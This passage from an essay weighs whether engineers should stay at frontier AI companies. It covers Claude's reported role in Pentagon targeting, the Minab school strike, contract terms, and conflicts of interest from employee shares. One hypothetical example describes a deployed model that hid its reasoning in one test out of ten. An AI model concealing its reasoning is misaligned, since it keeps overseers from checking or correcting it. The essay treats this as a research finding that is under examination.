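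The engineers at those headquarters are much closer to any killing, and know far more about it, than a colleague who trains the general model. They would deserve more of the blame for an unjust strike under the theories of complicity discussed earlier. But the colleague can't claim ignorance either, now that the contracts are public.

### What Claude did in the Iran war

Public reporting on AI in military operations is mostly about Claude, because Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put a model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Planners accessed Claude through Maven, which grew out of the project that Google's staff opposed in 2018. Maven now combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other information on one map. It also proposes targets and weapons, and lets commanders order a strike from the same screen.

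CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, about ten times as many as it could have managed before. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. According to The Decoder's summary of a Washington Post report, the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One argues that Claude did not recommend targets but served as an interface that made Maven's other components easier to use. Even as an interface, Claude could contribute a lot. An official quoted by CSIS said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from software that recognises objects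 in images.

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at least 175 people died, many of them young children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, but American intelligence records still showed the school as part of the base. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare also describes a preliminary military assessment in which the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but considers AI's role unclear.

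Dario Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he didn't know what part Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Amnesty International USA quotes his view that it did not cross Anthropic's red lines in any case, because "a human made that final call, not Claude".

He is right about the red line, which forbids only weapons that kill without a human decision. But the person who makes the final decision needs enough time and independent information to reject a bad target. If Maven proposes targets faster than people can check them, approval may become a formality. People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Nobody outside the military knows how long anyone spent checking the school, and planners may have listed it as a target before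 the war began. A developer that wants humans to have real control would have to ask about such checks, and Anthropic apparently lacked the information to do so.

### The case for taking part

Most people who aren't pacifists think a state may use force to repel an invasion, provided it doesn't deliberately attack civilians or cause them harm out of proportion to its aims. If Ukrainian soldiers may fight under those conditions, it would be strange to say nobody may build their equipment. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to that defence.

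However, a developer doesn't supply only the wars it approves of. The contract that strengthens deterrence against China also covered the capture of Venezuela's president, which many supporters of Ukraine would condemn. The argument from self-defence therefore justifies supplying a state only if that state's likely use of force is acceptable overall. People can reasonably disagree about whether the United States meets that condition, and a person's answer may change with the president.

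Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI also say that an elected government should decide how to use force. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Sam Altman told CNBC that companies should work with the military as long as it respects legal protections and "the few red lines" they share, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the companies, also worried that private corporations were making decisions about warfare that belong to states.

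This is a good argument against letting a company interrupt a battle because its chief executive dislikes the plan, but a poor one for selling AI to the armed forces in the first place. A doctor who refuses to take part in executions doesn't overrule the courts, and an engineer who won't build target-selection software leaves the government free to hire someone else. A refusal has more effect when there are very few suppliers, but it becomes a veto only if nobody else can do the work.

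Another argument is that better targeting may spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could behave better than frightened soldiers, because a machine doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. AI could also check a target against recent satellite images. Maven might have saved the children in Minab if someone had used it to look for changes at the target since 2013.

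But the same technology lets armed forces hit more targets. If Maven multiplies the number of strikes by ten, civilian deaths per strike have to fall by 90% to keep the total constant, unless the extra strikes end the war sooner. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but its most striking evidence is about efficiency. In military exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison doesn't show how many civilians would have died, so the claim that AI targeting spares them is still unproven.

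Finally, defenders of military work say that if a careful company abstains, others will do the work. Much of the race argument applies here, and events since February 2026 partly support the claim. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its competitors took over the work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was also starting to use frontier models tuned for military work and expected to finish replacing Claude about seven months after the refusal.

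So the refusal delayed little, and Anthropic lost any influence it had over how the Pentagon used Claude. But the Pentagon had just told Anthropic that it wouldn't accept limits from a supplier, so staying would have preserved much less influence than people who make this argument assume. An individual engineer's refusal has less effect if someone else can do the work, but that doesn't make an unjust use acceptable.

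### The case against

The most practical objection is that the models are unreliable. Even if a model scores well in tests, many of the targets it identifies can be wrong in a place where most people aren't fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area contains 100 enemy military vehicles and 9,900 civilian ones, and that a model classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It will find 99 of the military vehicles, but it will also mislabel 99 civilian vehicles as military, so half the vehicles on its target list will be civilian.

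Soldiers also kill people by mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws on the experience of an American platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment, but its title describes such a mistake. The fair comparison is between AI with human checks and people working without AI. The objection that AI makes deadly errors could also stop applying as models improve. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough for them. Anthropic may therefore not share an employee's view that no machine should ever choose whom to kill.

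In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom we could fairly hold responsible. The programmers may have warned that it might choose bad targets, and the more independently it acts, the less they can predict or control what it does. The officer who launched it didn't choose the victims. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible a "responsibility gap".

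One objection is that we hold an officer who fires old-fashioned artillery responsible for taking the risk, even though the officer doesn't know exactly whom it will hit. Sparrow answered that this becomes less fair as a weapon's actions become harder to predict. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied that responsibility is not the crucial question, and that some autonomous weapons could be acceptable if they distribute the risks of war fairly. They compared such weapons with other engineered products, for which regulators can set a tolerable rate of failure. A company would be to blame if it sold a weapon that failed more often.

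This weakens Sparrow's argument when applied to a well-tested weapon with narrow uses, but much less when applied to a general model whose failures nobody can list in advance. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) considers human control, limits built into a system's design and oversight throughout its life as ways to reduce the problem. All of these would also have to cover target selection. After Minab, the public could not tell whether to blame the agency with the outdated records, the officers who failed to check them, or the software. A Senate committee voted to restrict Pete Hegseth's travel money until he released the investigation. Someone may well be responsible for Minab, but secrecy can protect that person as effectively as a responsibility gap would. Before agreeing to sell, a developer could demand that the buyer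 keep records of how its model is used and let the developer see them after a disaster.

Opponents also fear that military AI will lead to more war. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000 and few soldiers are in danger, a government may find it easier to start a war and more tempting to extend it. Defenders can answer that body armour also reduces one side's casualties, and nobody wants to take it away from soldiers. Cheap drones have also helped Ukraine resist a larger army. I think the objection is serious for a country that often chooses whether to fight, but weak for one that is being invaded.

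### Consenting to "any lawful use"

"Any lawful use" terms raise a different problem, because a developer who accepts them agrees to uses nobody has yet described. Fortune (2026) reported the worry that the Pentagon could weaken OpenAI's limits by changing its own policies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, so weaker rules in future would not loosen the limits.

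The published wording supports OpenAI only in part. It gives a date for the Pentagon directive that requires testing of autonomous systems, but not for the rules that decide when OpenAI's models may not direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI also says that its models will run only in data centres, and that an autonomous weapon would need one on board. That is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected drone.

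Fortune (2026) reported that Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly dismissed the additional restrictions as "window dressing". According to The Intercept (2026), Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, had no confidence in their wording either, though Anthropic helps fund his political group. Outsiders can't determine whether these critics are right, because the government blacked out the whole section on oversight of the system before releasing the contract.

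Another document defined the models OpenAI would supply as having "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. OpenAI said it had rejected this language in a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon evidently wanted a more obedient model, but the public doesn't know exactly what it got.

The best defence of these terms is that no armed force could ask its supplier's permission for each operation. The terms also become stricter if the law does. In the summer of 2026 a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But a company can exclude a whole category of use without having to approve individual missions, as Anthropic tried to do. Amodei gave a good reason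 for this when he noted that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life.

### Warning the public and arming the state

Altman and Amodei both say that AI could be catastrophic and sell it to the world's most powerful military. They can do so without hypocrisy, because a person who thinks AI will be dangerous in anyone's hands may still want democracies to have it before their enemies do. OpenAI wrote that the American military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because its potential adversaries are adopting them, and that it had waited to sell for classified work until its safeguards were ready. It also said it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies.

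Anthropic's red line on mass surveillance fits its warnings particularly well, since AI could help a government escape the checks on its power. However, the line protects only people in the United States. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence, so an engineer in London could reasonably ask why the company's concern about surveillance doesn't extend to people in other countries.

Military sales are harder to reconcile with the fear of losing control of AI. Vivian Dong, whose organisation helped to obtain the contracts, objected that technology that had recently hacked websites on its own was now informing military decisions. The contracts also call for the companies to forecast the risks of future models, which Khlaaf considers a conflict of interest because they would be judging their own products. If replacing Claude took about seven months after a presidential order, a company that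 found a dangerous fault in a model the Pentagon relied on might not be able to withdraw it quickly. Neither chief executive has addressed this problem in these statements.

Amodei let his warnings affect what he sold, at great expense to Anthropic, but he applied them only to attacks made without human approval. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for those, yet Anthropic supplied it to a system that may leave people too little time to approve targets properly. He could also have set a standard for human checking during target selection.

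### Objecting to a particular war

People who refuse on moral grounds to fight are called conscientious objectors. American law has exempted some of them from conscription, but in *Gillette v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers only people who object to all wars. Someone who would have fought Hitler but considered the Vietnam War unjust had no right to refuse, partly because the government feared it couldn't judge such claims fairly.

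The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks people who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even if they obey every rule of combat, so they should judge each war separately. He accepts that soldiers often have excuses, such as youth, threats of punishment and lack of information. Well-paid AI researchers have fewer of these excuses, because nobody conscripts them and they can resign without going to prison.

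Selective refusal resembles an objection to a particular war, but it works only if the employer treats that war as a separate project. Armed forces usually don't buy AI separately for each war. An engineer who helped to train Claude in 2025 contributed a little to the strikes on Iran, whatever they thought of the war when it began. Under "any lawful use" terms, the engineer has to decide whether to contribute to future wars before knowing who will fight them or why.

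A few days after OpenAI signed its deal, Altman told staff that they might think the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion bad, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* added that the Pentagon would listen to advice about what the technology could do, but not to opinions about whether an operation was a good idea. An employee who accepts just wars and rejects unjust ones is therefore in much the same position as the objector to Vietnam, except that the employee can leave.

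### Is moving to another team enough?

During the Vietnam War, the United States let some conscientious objectors join the army as unarmed medics and gave others civilian work. Some who could have become medics refused because medics help an army keep fighting. An AI engineer who asks for a transfer has a similar choice. Moving from target selection to military logistics is like becoming a medic, while moving to a medical product looks more like civilian service.

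The transfer is less complete when both teams improve the same model. Still, improving a general ability is morally different from using military data to teach a model to rank targets. The engineer who improves the general ability has many legitimate purposes in mind, and civilians may get most of the benefit.

Whether a transfer away from military work is enough depends on the engineer's objection. Someone who accepts that a democracy needs weapons but can't bear to build them has good reason to transfer and no need to leave the company. Someone who thinks the Pentagon shouldn't have the model at all gains much less, because the contract remains and so does most of the engineer's contribution. That person would need another reason to stay, such as a realistic chance of changing the contract.

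The 2025 contracts allow the Pentagon to share its own test data with the companies and envisage improving frontier models for military tasks. If that data influences the training of the general model, an engineer on an apparently civilian team may be contributing to military work without knowing it. Engineers who transfer to avoid such work would need to ask their managers whether this happens. Parts of the answer may be classified, so they might not be able to tell whether they are still contributing to it.

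## Conflicts of interest and the conditions for staying

Even without secrecy, engineers who have all the facts could misjudge whether staying is justified, because they earn a living from the job. Bengio's admission that he had played down warnings about his own field suggests that intelligence and good intentions do little to prevent such misjudgments.

### Shares, vesting and donations

Frontier AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which vest over several years. Shares an employee already owns may fall in value if the company has to withdraw a model, so they can affect how dangerous the employee thinks the model is. An employee who leaves loses any unvested shares, so these mainly affect the decision to stay. At Anthropic no shares vest in the first six months, according to Axios, which is why Coxon left with none.

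Shares usually vest in installments, so an employee who resigns before the last one gives up the unvested shares. Suppose a company grants an engineer $8 million in shares over four years, and $500,000 of it vests every three months. The engineer could put off resigning until the next vesting date sixteen times. 80,000 Hours uses the term "golden handcuffs" and says that some people don't leave as soon as they think they should.

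Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made these sums enormous. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. Individual holdings vary widely. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reported that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more. Recent recruits probably have far less.

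Before the listing, Anthropic arranged for staff to sell some of their shares at a valuation of $350 billion. Investors were ready to spend as much as $6 billion but could not spend it all, because many employees preferred to keep their shares, according to SightsIn Plus. Staff can now watch the shares' public price all day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell 8.5% on the next. An employee with $40 million in shares would have lost $3.4 million on paper that second day.

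Few employees can sell much yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed to let staff and other insiders, except the founders, sell up to 10% of their combined holdings from the first day of trading. Most holders must keep the rest for up to 180 days. A Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), adds that most ordinary employees must sell through plans they set in advance, with a 60-day wait, and that many are eager to sell.

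Such plans help prevent insider trading, but they also mean that an engineer who learns a model has failed a safety test can't sell before the public finds out. The people who know most about Anthropic's next model will therefore have a large stake in it this winter, while the company decides whether to extend its six-week delay.

The money could eventually have the opposite effect. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised the possibility that newly rich staff will leave. Someone who has sold $5 million of shares can resign on principle more easily than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings.

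About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme for giving shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a long-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. Donors no longer profit from the shares they give away, but for a generous person, giving can make the conflict of interest worse. Suppose a long-serving employee has $10 million in shares. Without a pledge, a 10% fall in the price costs the employee $1 million. If the employee has pledged half, charities are due to receive $20 million after matching, so the same fall costs the employee $500,000 and the charities $2 million. An employee who expects those charities to save lives then has more reason to hope that the next model goes on sale.

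### The dispute over Carlsmith's shares

When Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character, a reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The reader thought people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if they conclude it isn't. Ideally they would sell their other AI investments too, but a stake in their own employer is much worse, because they have far more influence over its value.

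An Anthropic employee replied that owning shares hardly affected their decisions. The employee couldn't remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. They admitted that other things biased them, such as having friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know, and thought these mattered far more. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders were entitled to doubt the claim.

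Even if colleagues bias people more than shares do, there is still reason to refuse the shares and, as one commenter pointed out, to plan for the colleagues' influence as well. Shares are the easier problem to fix because a company can pay a safety tester in cash, whereas any tester it hires will have colleagues.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing shares would go far towards removing it, but he decided to accept them for now. He mentioned the good he could do by donating, but also security, freedom to choose his later work, and the chance to help his family or have children. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, and to reconsider the decision as he learned more about the job.

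He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. Replacing safety staff's shares with cash of the same value would remove the conflict without leaving them worse off. But if companies or their critics expected safety staff to give up shares without replacing them with cash, some able researchers might choose capabilities work instead.

That is a good objection to pay cuts, but it doesn't apply to cash of equal value. "For now" is a weak safeguard, because shares are easiest to refuse before they are worth much. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion in February 2026 to about $1.5 trillion at the listing, so an employee who put off the decision that winter would now have to give up roughly four times as much.

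Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, as a group of "financially disinterested" trustees. Anthropic evidently thinks that people with no money at stake are better placed to balance profit against the public good, but it applies this principle only to some people. It offered shares to Carlsmith, who helps to decide how Claude should behave. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees, who have the most money at stake, can together overrule the trust.

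One commenter argued, on the other side, that a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's own interest. An employee with shares can tell colleagues that a delay is right even though it will cost them all money. The commenter thought this works less well in public, where many people believe that talk of extinction is good for business. Anthropic's share price rose when it announced its delay, so outsiders can't be sure whether shareholders gain more from delaying or from continuing to build.

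The argument also considers only warnings, but approvals are more common and the public depends on them. In a hypothetical example, one new model in five is unsafe. A tester without shares objects to 90% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones, while a tester with shares objects to 70% of the unsafe models and 5% of the safe ones. A model has a 78% chance of being unsafe if the tester with shares objects to it, compared with 69% for the tester without. But a model that the tester with shares approves has a 7.3% chance of being unsafe, compared with 2.7% for the tester without. In this example, owning shares makes a tester's warnings somewhat more believable but their approvals much less so.

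### Evidence from other professions

The employee who said they never thought about the shares may have been telling the truth. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers played the two sides in a real lawsuit, brought by an injured motorcyclist against a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same case file and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. They then tried to agree on a settlement.

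When the volunteers knew their roles before they read the file, the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,500 higher than the driver's side on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. Each side had the same interests in both cases and a financial reason to guess correctly. Most of the bias arose during the reading, as they took in the evidence that suited them.

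People may be biased even without money at stake. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for a firm that did business with it. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules. This supports the Anthropic employee's view that belonging to a group is a powerful bias in itself, but it gives no reason to think that adding $40 million would make no difference.

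People tend to see such influence in others more readily than in themselves. *Of Principles and Pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001) surveyed 105 doctors in training about gifts and visits from drug companies. Sixty-one per cent said these did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not reliably remove its effects. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more if the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more if the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. They may have felt freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

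These experiments used small sums and artificial tasks. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) provides the best evidence from real work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year trial at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings, and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and their plants then cut their pollution.

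Some of the Gujarat auditors were probably lying, whereas nobody in the dispute over Carlsmith's shares accused Anthropic's staff of lying. But the trial suggests that changing who pays people, and checking their work, can achieve far more than trusting them to resist temptation. An AI company could similarly pay its safety testers in cash rather than shares and send a sample of their results to outside evaluators.

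### Conditions for staying

Most employees can't change how their company pays people, but they can make it harder to deceive themselves. 80,000 Hours advises anyone who takes a job at a frontier AI company to stay in touch with safety-minded people elsewhere, to notice what their work is for, and to be ready to quit. This advice and the safeguards Carlsmith set for himself suggest six conditions for staying, each of which an employee could meet in name only: a role that reduces risk, real influence, freedom to speak, written conditions for leaving, regular review with outsiders, and finances that make it possible to go.

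A role that reduces risk when someone accepts it may no longer do so a year later. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other posts, and warns employees to watch for changes to their duties. Because a job title doesn't show whether the work still reduces risk, a safety researcher could review the past month's work and ask how much of it the company would have paid for if it cared only about sales.

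Employees can easily overestimate their influence, because managers can listen politely without acting on what they hear. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power but, according to 80,000 Hours, reportedly never gave the team access to it. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends judging a company by what it spends and the deals it signs, not by its statements. It also says criticism carries more weight from someone who is very good at their job. That is probably true, but a person can spend years earning influence by making the company more successful and never find an issue important enough to use it on.

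Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to speak before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything about his own work there, but he can write about AI in general as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said he would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. An employee can have this freedom and still stay silent out of loyalty or tact. Employees who have published nothing unwelcome to the company in two years should consider whether they really had nothing unwelcome to say.

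The lawsuit experiment suggests writing down the conditions for leaving before accepting the job, or at least before the first shares vest. "I would leave if the company became reckless" is too vague to help, because a comfortable employee will rarely decide that it has. A better version might be "I will resign within 30 days if the company releases a model without the safeguards that its policy required on the day I joined." The date matters because companies rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did. An employee may later decide, perhaps rightly, that the condition was naive. Giving a copy to someone outside the company and promising to explain any change to that person would at least make it harder to drop the condition without noticing.

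That person should not depend on the company's success. 80,000 Hours warns employees against talking only to people who do. This is harder to avoid than it sounds, because even a friend at a safety charity may soon have a stake in Anthropic's share price. Canelakes cites an estimate that Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares to charity. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that some observers expect the biggest gains to go to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and that funds AI safety research.

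Even 80,000 Hours has ties to Anthropic. It discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who also co-founded Coefficient Giving, were connected to Anthropic through Moskovitz's early investment. According to Pollard, the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. These ties don't make 80,000 Hours' advice wrong, and the advice doesn't suggest an organisation trying to fill Anthropic's vacancies at any cost. But an employee's reviewers should include at least one person with no such connection, perhaps someone who thinks the company should close.

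The review needs to happen regularly because both the company and the employee change. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Someone who joined in 2022 because of the colleagues might not make the same choice today.

Financial independence is the simplest condition to check. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. But a good answer is easy to give, and someone with $10 million in locked-up shares may already have bought a house counting on their value. A stricter test is whether the employee could live for two years on savings not tied to the employer. Selling shares when the rules allow it would help, and would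 also make it easier to move to a government or an independent evaluator, because such employers may worry about a recruit who still has a stake in an AI company.

### A safety researcher and a defence engineer

Ruth, a hypothetical safety researcher, studies whether models hide their intentions. Her results help her company decide what to release, and her contract lets her publish them after a 30-day check for trade secrets. She has $4 million in vested shares and another $8 million unvested.

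She appears to be in a strong position, because her managers would probably neglect this research without her, and she has savings and a friend at a university who reviews her decision to stay every six months. But her right to publish has failed the only time the company had a reason to object. In two years she has published four papers about methods that worked. A fifth, which shows that a model already on sale hid its reasoning in one test out of ten, has been with the company's lawyers for five months.

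She should tell her managers that the delay breaks their agreement, and tell her friend that she will resign if the paper is not out within 60 days. She should also ask for her future pay in cash, and for an outside evaluator to check her judgements about releases. If the company publishes the paper, she will have better evidence for staying. If it doesn't, leaving will cost her $8 million, so she has good reason to make the decision now rather than on the sixtieth day.

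Owen, also invented, is an engineer at the same company. His manager has assigned him to a defence contract with "any lawful use" terms, and he adapts a model to rank possible targets. This work does nothing to keep AI under human control, so he needs a different justification, such as sparing civilians or helping a democracy defend itself. He can't know whether the work spares civilians without seeing how carefully officers check the model's suggestions, and the customer keeps that secret.

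He has some influence over the design, and could make the software record who approved each target and how long they took, although the customer might switch this off. He has much less freedom to speak. US law protects defence contractors' employees who report a substantial danger to public safety to an inspector general or to Congress, but he can't discuss classified work with a friend, and he could tell an outside reviewer only that he was uneasy. He could write down that he will leave if the model contributes to an unlawful strike, but he might never find out that it had.

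Owen can fully meet only the financial condition. If he thinks his country's likely wars are just, he may still decide that the work is right, but he will be trusting people he cannot check. If he has serious doubts, he should ask for a transfer soon, because a security clearance and a promotion would give him new reasons to stay. If the company refuses, he would have stronger grounds for leaving than Ruth, who can at least find out within 60 days whether her employer keeps its word.
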